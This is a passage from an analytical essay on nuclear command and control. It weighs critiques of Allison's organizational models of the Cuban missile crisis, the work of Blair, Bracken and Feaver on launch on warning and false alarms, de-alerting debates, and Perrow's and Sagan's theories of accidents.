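### Simple routines and complicated behavior

Allison's most useful-looking prediction is that an organization will do tomorrow roughly what it is doing today. Bendor and Hammond reply that this does not follow from the premise that it uses simple rules. One of their examples is a rule in which each decision depends only on the one before:

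$$x_{t+1} = k\,x_t(1 - x_t)$$

Suppose that an air force keeps a share x of its bombers on alert, and that its staff set next month's share to kx(1 − x). They raise the share when it is low and cut it sharply when it is very high, because the crews are exhausted. With k = 2 and a starting share of 0.4, the next values are 0.48 and 0.4992. The share soon settles at one half, and from then on anyone who predicts that next month's share will equal this month's will be right.

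When k is 3.7, the value Bendor and Hammond use, and the share again starts at 0.4, the next ten values are 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913, 0.293, 0.766, 0.664, 0.826 and 0.532. An observer would probably take these for random numbers, although the rule involves no chance. Small errors in the starting share also grow. If it is 0.41, the tenth value is about 0.83, not 0.53.

Bendor and Hammond describe three other ways to reach the same result. A rule can respond to varying inputs, as a fire company's does. A few rules can also combine in an enormous number of ways, and Bendor and Hammond find it odd that Allison used chess to illustrate constraint, since its six kinds of pieces produce more games than anyone could ever play. Finally, when an organization has many rules, an outsider may know all of them and still not know which one an official will apply, which is the usual difficulty in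 predicting a judge's decisions.

They say these are logical possibilities, not findings about real agencies. They show that simple rules don't guarantee predictable behavior, but Allison may still be right that many organizations change slowly. The result is not very reassuring about nuclear forces, because if simple procedures can produce erratic behavior, a long run of uneventful years is weaker evidence that the next year will be uneventful too.

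Bendor and Hammond also object that Allison compares organizations with a perfectly rational individual, which naturally makes them look clumsy. Herbert Simon, from whom Allison took much of Model II, thought that routines let people with limited cognitive abilities accomplish things they could never manage alone. Bendor and Hammond ask how well the United States would have photographed Cuba or run a blockade without any procedures.

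They also describe how the US Navy had several teams work separately on one key component of its Polaris missile. If each of n teams succeeds with probability p, and their results are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For four teams with an even chance each, that is about 94%. An organization can therefore be more reliable than any of its parts, though this depends heavily on the parts succeeding or failing independently.

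### Presidents and the bureaucracies they choose

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, called the bureaucratic view of foreign policy misleading, dangerous and compelling. It was misleading because it hid the president's power. A president appoints the heads of departments, can dismiss them, and decides whose advice he hears. Robert Kennedy's job as attorney general, for example, gave him no claim to a place in the ExCom. The officials who bargain in Model III are not independent players, because one of them, the president, picked the others and probably picked people who shared his values.

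Krasner thinks the most important American decision was the first one, to reject both inaction and diplomacy alone. Allison lists the political consequences that made these options unattractive to Kennedy. Krasner answers that another president might have accepted those consequences, so the explanation must include what Kennedy valued.

Krasner thought the theory was politically dangerous because voters can punish leaders for bad policy only if leaders control policy. If the Vietnam War was the product of a bureaucracy that no president could control, nobody deserves blame for it. He suspected that leaders would rather people think them ineffectual than evil, and that this helps to explain the theory's appeal.

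Allison was less accurate about some details. Ten days passed between the approval of a U-2 flight and the photographs. He attributed five of them to the quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force, and the rest to engine trouble and bad weather. But that quarrel apparently also caused the failed flight of 9 October, so five days seems too few.

Krasner is more persuasive about the air strike, where the faulty estimate may have made little difference. Even if the Air Force had promised success, Robert Kennedy would still have objected on moral grounds. The president had also learned at the Bay of Pigs to distrust military estimates, and a blockade left him free to bomb later. Bendor and Hammond reach a similar view of Model III, finding little sign of bargaining in the ExCom and no evidence that the president preferred anything to the blockade. Allison had allowed that an outcome might simply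 be one group's victory, which protects Model III from this objection but means that the model rules out very little.

Krasner largely conceded Allison's point that leaders have limited control over how their decisions are carried out. He found the passages on this the most chilling in the book, and concluded that the risks in October 1962 were greater than Kennedy knew. Elsewhere he argued that bureaucracies make policy only when a president isn't paying attention, which he considered the president's own failure. That argument fits an issue like Vietnam, which lasted for years, better than it fits a radar warning or a single missile crew, because no president can watch them all. Holding leaders responsible for the rules their subordinates work under is probably the best way to keep Krasner's point about blame without denying Allison's point about control.

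### The "as if" defense

Someone could also admit that a state is not a single mind but deny that this matters. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. An expert billiard player doesn't solve equations before each shot, but the equations predict his shots well because he plays as if he did. By the same reasoning, we should judge a theory that treats states as unitary rational actors by how well it predicts what they do. Bendor and Hammond accept a modest version of this argument. They say that treating each country as one unit saves effort and lets scholars concentrate on the relations between countries.

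Allison answers this by considering how well the rational actor model predicts. In *Essence of Decision* he remarked that an imaginative analyst can find goals that make any pattern of behavior look like the best choice. If so, the model's fit with past events is very weak evidence for it. Predictions made with the model in advance can be badly wrong, as his example of the fleet at Pearl Harbor is meant to show.

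Another reason to doubt the analogy is that governments have had only a handful of nuclear crises, with different people in charge each time. Billiard players become experts by taking thousands of shots, and firms that misjudge their costs go bankrupt, but practice and elimination have had little chance to make governments behave as if they were rational. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 fits the "as if" theory, but also fits moderate risk and good luck.

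The defense still seems reasonable for the question of whether a government would deliberately attack a well-armed rival, but not for wars that begin with a fault or a false warning.

### The blockade line

Kennedy's admirers wrote most of the early histories of the crisis. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, describes how later accounts stopped presenting it as brilliant crisis management and came to see it as a "dangerous draw" that owed much to miscalculation, late compromise and luck. That shift favors Allison's overall argument, but some of his specific accounts have held up less well.

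The best-known claim is that the Navy ignored Kennedy's order to move the blockade closer to Cuba. Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir that the president had the line moved in from 800 miles to 500 on the evening of 23 October. Krasner repeated the 800-mile version and also thought the Navy had failed to carry out the order promptly. In a 1978 research note, Dan Caldwell tried to establish the facts from the positions of eleven ships.

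The fullest examination is by Bouchard (1988), in *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, a Stanford dissertation that uses declassified messages and interviews with naval officers. Bouchard faults Caldwell's method, because only five of the eleven ships had stations on the line and some of the positions date from before they arrived. From the Navy's records he finds that twelve destroyers took up stations on 24 October along an arc 500 nautical miles from the eastern tip of Cuba, beyond the range of Cuban aircraft. There had never been a line at 800 miles, and the Navy did not move the 500-mile line until 30 October. (The Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962* has Soviet merchant ships still stopping at "the 500-mile line" on the 31st.)

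So Allison was right that the ships had stayed about 500 miles out. Bouchard considers four explanations of what Kennedy did that evening.

- Kennedy gave a clear order and the Navy refused it. Bouchard finds this inconceivable. The White House plotted the ships' positions on its own charts, and McNamara visited the Navy's command center at least once a day, so both men would have noticed.
- Kennedy wrongly believed that the line was at 800 miles, and McNamara corrected him. But the head of the Navy had briefed the president on the 500-mile plan two days earlier.
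- Kennedy raised the idea of moving the line from 500 miles to 300, and his advisers talked him out of it.
- Kennedy asked McNamara to delay the first boardings and suggested moving the line as one way to do it. McNamara and the Navy left the line alone and agreed to board no Soviet ship until it reached the 500-mile arc.

Bouchard prefers the last of these. It is an inference, and he relies partly on Admiral Anderson, who had an interest in denying that he had disobeyed the president. But it explains why nobody in the White House complained. It also fits Bouchard's discovery that Robert Kennedy's memoir describes another request as an order. Kennedy wrote that the president had ordered the Jupiter missiles out of Turkey, but the president's memorandum of August 1962 only called for a study.

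Allison's inference that Kennedy let the tanker *Vinnitsa* through also fails, because a CIA report of 25 October shows that the ship was already well inside the line when the blockade began.

The same records contain better evidence for Model II. After the Berlin crisis of 1961 Kennedy had asked for plans to blockade Cuba, and the Atlantic Fleet issued one on 3 October 1962, before anyone had photographed a missile there. In the recording of the ExCom's meeting on the evening of 16 October, McNamara proposes a blockade as a middle course between diplomacy and bombing, earlier than Allison's account of the blockade as a fallback would suggest. The option was available partly because an organization had prepared it. However, the fleet had planned a total blockade, and between 18 and 21 October naval staffs changed the plan to a limited one aimed only at offensive weapons. That is much quicker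 than Allison's account of fixed programs suggests, and it supports Bendor and Hammond's view that routines can be flexible.

Bouchard also criticizes how Kennedy and McNamara divided authority. They issued standing rules to the commanders at sea but tried to direct some operations themselves by telephone and radio, usually without saying which decisions they reserved for themselves. A captain could have believed he had authority the president never meant to give him. This confusion can arise even when everyone obeys orders, and it is probably a more common hazard than an admiral who defies one.

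### The U-2 shot down over Cuba

According to Soviet accounts published decades later, two deputies of General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, gave the order to shoot down the U-2 over the island on 27 October when they could not reach him, and Moscow had not authorized it. An analyst using Model I would naturally have concluded that Khrushchev had decided to raise the stakes.

On 23 October Kennedy had approved a policy for such an attack, which Bouchard quotes from the ExCom's minutes. If the evidence of hostile action was clear, the military would recommend immediate retaliation against the most likely missile site. Kennedy would make the decision, or McNamara would if Kennedy could not be found. The attack on the 27th clearly met the conditions, and Cuban guns had also fired at low-flying Navy planes that day. But Kennedy had just sent Khrushchev a letter, and he held back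 to give him time to answer. According to Krasner, Kennedy overruled the ExCom to do so.

Officers well below the head of government killed an American pilot on the most dangerous day of the crisis. This is the strongest evidence in the crisis for Allison's view of control, though he could not have known about the officers' role in 1968. The episode is also good evidence for Krasner. Kennedy could stop the American response because he had reserved that decision in advance and was paying attention when it had to be made. If he had let local commanders fire back, two sets of officers might have begun a battle that neither leader wanted.

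Nobody can say how such a battle would have ended. In a talk published by the Navy Department Library on the Soviet evidence, the speaker noted that Americans and Russians still disagreed about what Moscow would have done after an American air strike or invasion.

### Which claims survive

| Allison's claim | Test of logic | Test of the archives |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations shape the facts and options that reach leaders | Survives | Survives, although the Navy adapted its plan in days |
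| Simple routines make behavior predictable | Fails as a general rule | Mixed |
| Policy comes from bargaining among officials | Too loosely stated to test | Weak for the choice of the blockade |
| The Navy resisted Kennedy's order about the line | Not applicable | Probably false |
| Leaders do not fully control their forces in a crisis | Survives | Survives, most clearly in the loss of the U-2 |

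New documents can correct factual details, such as a ship's position, but they cannot distinguish between two models that make the same assumptions. Allison and Zelikow drew on new material from Soviet and American archives for the second edition, but Bernstein found in 2000 that the first edition's conceptual problems were still unresolved. This limit on what documents can do may be part of what he had in mind.

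Neither test does much to support or weaken Allison's claim that the risk of nuclear war is more sensitive to organizations than to the balance of forces. He did not derive the claim from his models, and the archives cover only one crisis. A United States Institute of Peace report discusses an essay by the military historian Eliot Cohen, who called that crisis unrepresentative of others since the war. Presidents do not usually spend two weeks watching individual ships, but people run nuclear forces every day.

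## Studies of nuclear command and control: Steinbruner, Bracken and Blair

Allison argued in 1968 that the risk of nuclear war depends on who is physically able to fire a missile and under what procedures, but he knew very little about either. Most strategists of the following decade instead estimated how many missiles, bombers and submarines would survive a surprise attack, and considered the balance stable if enough of them did. But the crew of a surviving missile cannot retaliate if everyone with the authority to order a launch is dead, or if the order never reaches them.

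The political scientist John Steinbruner made this argument in "Nuclear Decapitation", a *Foreign Policy* article from the winter of 1981–82. Decapitation is an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. Steinbruner thought that fewer than 100 well-aimed warheads could do this to the United States, although many of its weapons would survive. According to other Cold War estimates, either superpower could be decapitated with a number of warheads equal to 1% to 5% of its arsenal.

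Paul Bracken, in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), was more worried about the hours before an attack. Each superpower used sensors to monitor the other's forces and had routines for raising its alert when the other seemed to be preparing for war. One side's precaution could look like a threat to the other, so the two organizations might push each other to full alert even though neither leader wanted a war. By then, Bracken thought, the president would act more as a safety catch than a trigger, holding back many commanders who were ready to fire.

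Blair (1985), in *Strategic Command and Control*, reviewed three decades of attempts to fix the American system and concluded that it still could not manage an effective retaliatory strike. He thought this weakness also invited a Soviet first strike. In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), he examined both superpowers' systems and focused on the danger of inadvertent war.

### How Blair knew

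Blair was a launch officer for Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based type, from 1972 to 1974. In *Loose cannons* (2020) he describes a night in Montana during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war when the Pentagon told his crew to get ready to fire. He and his crewmate took their keys and codes from the safe and strapped themselves into their chairs. He later learned that President Nixon had gone to bed "under the influence", and that Henry Kissinger and a few other officials had ordered the worldwide alert while Nixon slept. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, by the former arms-control official Ford (2010), describes the same alert as an American signal meant to deter Soviet intervention. Both descriptions may be accurate, but Ford's does not mention that the president was asleep.

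Blair later supported the Air Force's flying command post and then studied the system as a civilian. In the mid-1980s he wrote a secret report on it for a research office of Congress. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger confiscated the report and refused to return it. For the 1993 book, Blair talked with many American and Russian experts, including Russian officers who had served in launch crews on land and in submarines.

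Blair's knowledge of launch crews is hard to fault. When analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas wrote that a crew needed 11 minutes to receive, check and carry out a launch order, he could answer from experience that it took three at most. His evidence about presidents and generals is weaker, because he often relies on what a retired officer told him in private. Nobody else can check those conversations, and officers who are willing to talk to a well-known critic may not be typical. However, the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that obtains secret government papers, has now published some independent evidence in a collection on launch on warning that runs from 1958 to the Reagan years.

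### Why weak command leads to quick launch

Blair's launch capsule lay six stories underground and hung from giant shock absorbers, but Soviet warheads could still have destroyed it along with the four other capsules that controlled the same 50 missiles. Most of the higher command posts were no safer. The best hope was Looking Glass, a command plane that circled the middle of the country day and night with a general on board. Its most reliable radios had a short range, and the three-mile antenna it trailed tended to jam as it unspooled. Scientists had also predicted that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would burn out the plane's electronics, leaving the pilot unable to steer within minutes.

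In the deterrence condition, p is the probability of retaliation. It can be no higher than the chance that weapons survive multiplied by the chance that an order then reaches them. If those chances are 90% and 20%, p is at most 18%. Counting only surviving weapons would put it at up to 90%, but 18% is still far above the 1% needed to deter an attacker who would lose 1,000 from retaliation. A weak command system therefore shouldn't tempt a government to attack if it is otherwise content with peace, and Blair's claim that such a system invites a first strike seems too strong for calm times.

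In a crisis, however, a state that doesn't attack may be attacked itself. In Schelling's model of surprise attack, the more a successful first strike is worth, the less a state has to fear an enemy attack before striking becomes the better choice. Vulnerable command posts make a first strike worth more, because destroying them could paralyze forces that would otherwise survive.

Military planners had another problem, whatever tempted the enemy. Their job was to destroy a list of targets, and during the Cold War about three quarters of the Soviet targets were nuclear forces. If the United States waited for Soviet warheads to land, it would lose too many of its own missiles and command posts to carry out the plan. According to Blair, the command system adapted in two ways, each with its own danger.

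Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan practiced predelegation, giving senior military commanders advance authority to order a nuclear strike if the enemy had already used nuclear weapons and communications with the country's leaders had failed. Those commanders passed the authority down to other generals and admirals, usually with two stars. In *Mad Fiction*, Blair (2014) writes that Kennedy's advisers thought this could easily lead to an unauthorized launch, but that Kennedy did not want to contradict Eisenhower on a military question. Kennedy neither renewed nor revoked the instructions. General Thomas Power, who commanded the strategic forces during the Cuban missile crisis, had no doubt that he could order a strike if he lost contact with the president.

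Predelegation makes decapitation less useful to an enemy. It also means officers must hold valid launch codes, and an underground launch crew could not have known whether an order came from the president or from a general acting alone. Blair says Bill Clinton's administration withdrew the authority in about 1993 but left the codes in military hands.

The Soviet Union had the same weakness but dealt with it differently, because its leaders would not let commanders decide for themselves. It built a system called Perimeter, also known as the "dead hand". Blair, in *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, a working paper from about 1998, explains that the General Staff can switch Perimeter on if the leaders fail to respond to an apparent attack. If the system's sensors then detect nuclear explosions on Russian territory and it loses contact with the General Staff, special rockets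 broadcast signals that fire the missiles without any action by their crews.

The other adaptation was launch on warning, which meant firing before the enemy's warheads landed. In 1968 planners at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, called it the best military answer to one kind of Soviet attack. They described it as "politically unacceptable" but expected the objections to fade, and they noted which safety rules and crew checklists would have to change. Launch on warning became practical in the early 1970s, when new satellites could detect a launch within about a minute. Blair's crew rehearsed it so often that they could launch their missiles within a minute or two of an order.

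The SAC history is good evidence for Model II, because the planners worked out much of the routine before any political leader approved it. General Lee Butler, a later head of the strategic forces, said that official policy was to absorb the first attack, but that in practice the system pushed the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair argues that by the time a president had to choose, waiting would have looked like accepting defeat. He does not go so far as to say that officers would have overruled a president who preferred to wait.

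### The minutes available

Blair's timeline for an attack by Russian land-based missiles shows how little room there is for judgment.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the hot exhaust of the rising missiles |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that an attack is under way |
| 4–9 | Officers contact the president and call advisers into a conference |
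| 9–10 | A Pentagon duty officer describes the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | Radars pick up the missiles in flight, and the president decides |
| 17–20 | The president gives an identifying code, and the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, aim and unlock their missiles, and send the launch signals |
| 22–27 | American missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

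The president has about six minutes to decide. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs may not reach the telephone in time, and neither has to approve the order. The warning teams have about three minutes to judge their data, and Blair says that crews who took eight minutes over two serious false alarms lost their jobs. He also reports an exercise in which Strategic Command, SAC's successor, relayed a practice launch order as a real one.

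Missiles from submarines near the American coast would halve the flight time, and low-flying cruise missiles might arrive without warning. A Pentagon study in 1981 tested a Soviet attack that began with submarine missiles aimed at command posts and communications. This left only 3.5 minutes to assess the warning, decide and send the order, and no combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough. The study rated the chance of reliably carrying out a launch on warning as "extremely low". So the policy may fail in the attack that most threatens the command system, while still exposing the country to mistakes every day.

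### Always and never

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying conflict the "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to fire when they give the order and never to fire otherwise. A lock on a warhead makes unauthorized use harder, but the code to open it might not arrive in wartime. Sharing the code with more people reduces that risk but makes unauthorized use easier.

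The arrangements for a Minuteman squadron are a compromise between the two aims. Five crews of two officers control its 50 missiles, and normally two crews must "vote" to launch. In case the other four crews are dead, a single crew's vote can also launch the missiles after a delay of at least 30 minutes, but any surviving crew can veto the launch.

The compromise between checking launch orders and obeying them quickly sometimes clearly favors one side. In the 1990s, Pentagon investigators found that hackers could take over a radio station the Navy used to send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that submarine crews would not immediately obey an unexpected order. Submarines are hard to find, so their crews have time to check. The Air Force did not extend this precaution to Minuteman crews, because they could lose their missiles in a surprise attack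 if they delayed.

Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020), in *Right of Launch*, describe a less obvious danger in a limited nuclear war. A president who orders a small strike normally releases only the codes for those missiles. But a president who is about to board a helicopter, and may lose communications, has good reason to release a universal code that unlocks everything. Crews could then fire all their weapons without further permission. This would give many people the opportunity to launch, whether on purpose or through a misunderstanding, though the paper does not suggest that officers are waiting for a chance to start a war. Even if the fighting stopped an hour later, replacing the codes would often take a full day at a missile base, and submarines might need days or weeks to return to port. Blair, Philippe and Weiner doubt that any command system could be flexible enough for such a war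 and also reliably prevent unauthorized launch.

### What a warning is worth

The few minutes for assessment matter because even a good sensor is usually wrong when it reports a very rare event. Let a be the probability of an attack before the alarm, d the chance that the sensor detects a real attack, and f the chance that it reports one when there is none. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, says that

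$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,a}{d\,a + f(1-a)}$$

Suppose the sensor detects 95% of attacks and has a 5% false-alarm rate. On a quiet day, the prior probability of attack might be 1 in 10,000. In a million such cases, the sensor would detect 95 of 100 attacks and raise 49,995 false alarms, so an alarm would mean about a 0.2% chance of a real attack. If a crisis had raised the prior to 10%, the same alarm would mean about a 68% chance.

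These figures are illustrative, but an actual estimate from 1969 leads to a similar result. Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on Nixon's staff, reported that half of the initial warnings from one type of radar were false, and that a new satellite might give one false alarm a year. If the satellite missed nothing and the chance of a Soviet attack in a year was 1 in 1,000, about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

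A second sensor is the natural remedy. It helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's, because both then give a false alarm together in only 0.25% of cases (5% of 5%). The table also covers sensors that share some or all of their errors.

| Evidence | Prior of 1 in 10,000 | Prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.2% | 68% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 3.5% | 98% |
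| Two alarms, second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 0.4% | 80% |
| Two alarms, identical errors | 0.2% | 68% |

In engineering, a common-mode failure occurs when one fault disables several safeguards that were supposed to be independent. For example, two sensors might send their data through the same faulty computer, or a crew that already expects an attack might misread both screens. The McDonnell Douglas analysts assumed no such failure would occur when they called the chance of matching false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal", which is true only if nothing connects the sensors.

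According to Blair, officers at NORAD, the North American air defense headquarters, in practice gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, meaning information about whether the enemy seemed to be preparing for war. They reported an attack with high confidence if any two of the three were positive. During a crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so one false alarm from a satellite or a radar could produce a high-confidence report. With the illustrative figures, the probability of an attack after such a report might be 68% in a crisis but only 3.5% in quiet times, when the report would come from two independent alarms.

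The officers were right to take the crisis into account, since tension makes an attack more likely, but they mistakenly counted it as another sensor, even though it contains no information about whether missiles are in the air. If Bracken is right, some of the enemy's preparations would be a response to American ones, so an American alert could help produce the intelligence that made the next false alarm believable.

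No formula can supply the prior probability of an attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, an analysis of the American warning system, treats probability as a degree of belief. Two careful officers with different priors could therefore see the same screen and reach different conclusions. RAND notes in a paper on Russia and the United States that analysts generally assume the risk of nuclear use rises with tension between the two countries. Leaders also have the least time and patience for doubt when tension is high.

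### Doubts inside the government

Declassified papers show that officials understood the danger from the beginning. Around 1960, analysts for the National Security Council pointed out that a commander can recall a bomber but not a missile, and they considered it essential not to launch missiles on a false warning. In the early 1960s an Air Force general cited launch on warning to justify a new satellite. A witness recalled that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, was furious and answered that the United States would never do it under Kennedy, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The story is second-hand, and McNamara had told a senator in 1961 that 15 minutes' warning was enough to launch many missiles before the enemy's arrived. That statement is compatible with the story, because it described what the forces could do rather than what he would allow.

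By 1978 Pentagon analysts had apparently concluded that the United States had a working capability to launch on warning. They thought it might strengthen deterrence but advised against relying on it to protect the missiles. A president could decide in a few minutes, they wrote, but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." Planners put the option into the nuclear war plan anyway on 1 October 1979, under the name "launch under attack", which the Joint Chiefs defined the same way as launch on warning.

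William Odom, a lieutenant colonel on the White House security staff, objected to the option that autumn. He wrote in a memorandum that the warning system was "just not good enough" to show that the missiles were under attack. He also found that hardly anyone had thought about the targets, many of which were Soviet silos that would already be empty. And if the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first attack would destroy many of the incoming American warheads. Odom wanted the option canceled, but his memorandum probably went no higher than his boss. In the 1980s planners expanded the option from land-based missiles to include bombers and submarines.

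In his 1981 directive on nuclear war planning, Ronald Reagan avoided a clear choice about launch on warning. The United States would not rely on it in an "irrevocable manner", but Soviet planners were to remain very uncertain about what the United States would do.

These papers support Blair in showing that insiders made serious objections, that no one seems to have answered them, and that the routine kept growing. But they also contain evidence against a purely organizational explanation. At a 1975 meeting, Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep the Soviet Union guessing about whether the United States would launch on warning, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw no harm in seeming irrational. This was a deliberate strategy, close to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. Political leaders wanted the option of launching on warning for its effect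 on the enemy, while military planners wanted it to protect their war plan.

### The case for being able to launch quickly

In the early 1970s Harold Brown, a physicist who later became Jimmy Carter's secretary of defense, had explained the deterrent value of launch under attack. A Soviet planner who hoped to destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos would have to consider that the silos might be empty when the warheads arrived. Brown thought this made the attack "a relatively risky and unattractive" idea. He admitted that the tactic might fail, and he wanted the president to have the capability without a doctrine that committed him to using it. The physicist Richard Garwin also argued, in a 1979–80 article, that launch under attack could strengthen deterrence when the silos were vulnerable.

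In terms of the deterrence condition, the option raises p a little and also raises q, the yearly chance of a war that nobody chose. When submarines already keep p well above the threshold, the benefit is small, which supports Blair's argument. Brown could reply that Soviet leaders might have doubted whether a president would answer an attack on missile silos by firing submarine missiles at cities, since the Soviets would then do the same to American cities. If so, the real p for that kind of attack was lower than one would estimate by counting submarines. The disagreement is partly about how cautious Soviet leaders were, which neither man could measure.

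Ford's main complaint is that critics confuse the option of launching on warning with a policy of doing so. Both countries spent many billions on submarines and other weapons that can survive an attack, which would have made little sense if they had planned simply to launch on warning. Blair accepts that launch on warning was not official policy but thinks the weakness of the command system would have forced leaders into it anyway.

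The practical dispute is over de-alerting, which means changing nuclear forces so that they take hours or days to launch, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles. A false alarm would then pass before anyone could act on it. In 2015 a commission led by General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called for an end to launch on warning and for the United States and Russia to take 20% of their nuclear forces off alert within a year (Global Zero, *Hair-Trigger Alert*). Deaile and Mauroni's *The Need for Nuclear Alerts* (2015) defended the existing practice.

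Ford gives the fuller argument against de-alerting. Suppose each side needs 24 hours to put its warheads back, and one starts six hours before the other. Once it finishes, it has six hours in which it can strike an enemy that cannot strike back. Both sides know this, so in a crisis both will want to start early, much as the European powers hurried to mobilize in 1914. Inspections could make matters worse, because each side would learn at once that the other had begun. Without inspections, each would have a reason to cheat. Ford therefore thinks de-alerting would give leaders more time after a warning but less time earlier in the crisis, before they felt forced to take a provocative step.

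Blair conceded that de-alerted rivals would be "prone to breakneck re-alerting" in a crisis. Kristensen concedes less. In *New Report*, defending a study he wrote with Matthew McKinzie, he calls the re-alerting race a "straw man" that exaggerates the risk and ignores the benefits. The race seems a stronger objection to some de-alerting measures than to others, because winning it is valuable only if the loser's weapons are easy to destroy before they are ready. Warheads in a known depot may well be, but submarines hidden at sea would survive even if they needed a day to prepare their missiles, as Blair proposed in the 1990s.

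As candidates, George W. Bush criticized high alert and Barack Obama promised to take weapons off "hair-trigger alert", but neither changed the policy as president. Obama's 2010 nuclear review gave the same reason as Ford for keeping the weapons on alert, that an enemy might attack before re-alerting was complete. The National Security Archive suggests that both presidents may have wanted to avoid a fight with the Pentagon. The first explanation fits Model I and the second fits Model III, and the published record does not rule out either.

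Ford and Blair agree more about the remedy than about the diagnosis. Both want command posts and communications that can survive an attack, so that a president can wait before responding. Ford would add missile defenses and leave the forces on alert, expecting leaders to have less reason to launch quickly. Blair thought that the United States should stop planning and training for launch on warning, and that annual spending on command and warning systems might have to double from $4 billion.

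### American and Russian practice in 2025 and 2026

The United States and Russia both appear to have kept the option of launching on warning through 2025 and 2026. Neither publishes its launch procedures, so outsiders rely on official doctrine and estimates of the forces on alert. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that about 2,100 warheads were on high alert on ballistic missiles at the start of 2025, nearly all of them American or Russian.

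Under US guidance from 2013, the Pentagon was to rely less on launch on warning but keep it available to the president, and Blair wrote in 2020 that this was still in force. An article in War on the Rocks quotes later guidance to "retain the option of launching those forces promptly". The stated reasons are to deter a surprise attack, preserve options and maximize decision time. Critics object mainly to the lack of time, so the last reason presumably reflects Ford's concern with the earlier stages of a crisis, when forces already on alert need no provocative preparations.

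Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable information about a ballistic missile attack on itself or its allies, which permits launch on warning but does not require it. Vladimir Putin had described something similar in 2018. Blair believed that launch on warning had long been central to Russian planning. In about 1998 he wrote that Russia depended on it more than the United States did, partly because Russia usually had only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that the Soviet Union never had a launch-on-warning posture. Blair's account of the Soviet side relies heavily on interviews, and very few documents are available to settle the disagreement.

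## Accident archives: Sagan's test of two theories of safety

Blair studied how the command system would probably behave in a nuclear war, while Scott Sagan looked for evidence of how it had already gone wrong. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used declassified files and freedom-of-information requests to find near-accidents, including several that were previously unknown, in the American nuclear forces. A near-accident is an event that could have led to disaster if further safeguards had failed, although people often disagree about how close it came. Sagan used these incidents to test two theories about how well organizations can manage dangerous technology.

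### Perrow and normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argues that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled.

A system is interactively complex when separate small failures can combine in ways nobody expected and the operators cannot understand in time. Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's study explains how this happened at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979. Two cooling pumps stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and caused a false control signal. Emergency pumps started as designed, but they pushed against valves that someone had closed during maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown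 the valves were closed. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck. The operators thought it had closed because a control panel light showed that the plant had sent the signal to close it. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons of cooling water. Meanwhile, the operators followed their standard procedure for a different problem and reduced the emergency water supply.

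Tight coupling means that one failure spreads to other parts before anyone can intervene. The first four faults at Three Mile Island occurred within 13 seconds, and reactor fuel keeps producing heat for days after a shutdown, so the operators could not pause the process to think. A university is also complex but loosely coupled. If the registrar loses a file, classes continue and someone has weeks to find it.

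By "normal" Perrow means that the danger comes from the system's own design, not that accidents are frequent. He remarks, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He is skeptical of adding alarms and backups, because they make the system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, for example, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Perrow also thinks these systems need two incompatible kinds of management. Operators on the spot must be free to improvise when failures combine unpredictably. But when failures spread quickly, someone at the center must control what everyone does, because one operator's improvisation can ruin another's.

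### High reliability theory

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at Berkeley noticed that some hazardous organizations had far fewer accidents than Perrow's argument suggests. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project*, explains that the group deliberately chose cases with excellent records. They began with the federal air traffic control system, the electricity operations of a California power company, and peacetime flying from two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. They spent long periods watching people work and interviewing them. Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist who worked with Roberts, came to stress the importance of noticing small signs of trouble and deferring to whoever knows most about a problem.

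High reliability theory is the view that good design, redundancy, training and learning can make hazardous organizations almost free of serious accidents. Sagan says the theory's supporters expect well-designed organizations to "compensate for well-known human frailties" (quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019). The table compares the conditions they rely on with the objections Sagan drew mainly from Perrow.

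| Condition | Why it should prevent accidents | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders put safety first | They pay for safety and make sure that everyone knows it matters | Safety competes with other goals, and leaders may not know what their subordinates are doing |
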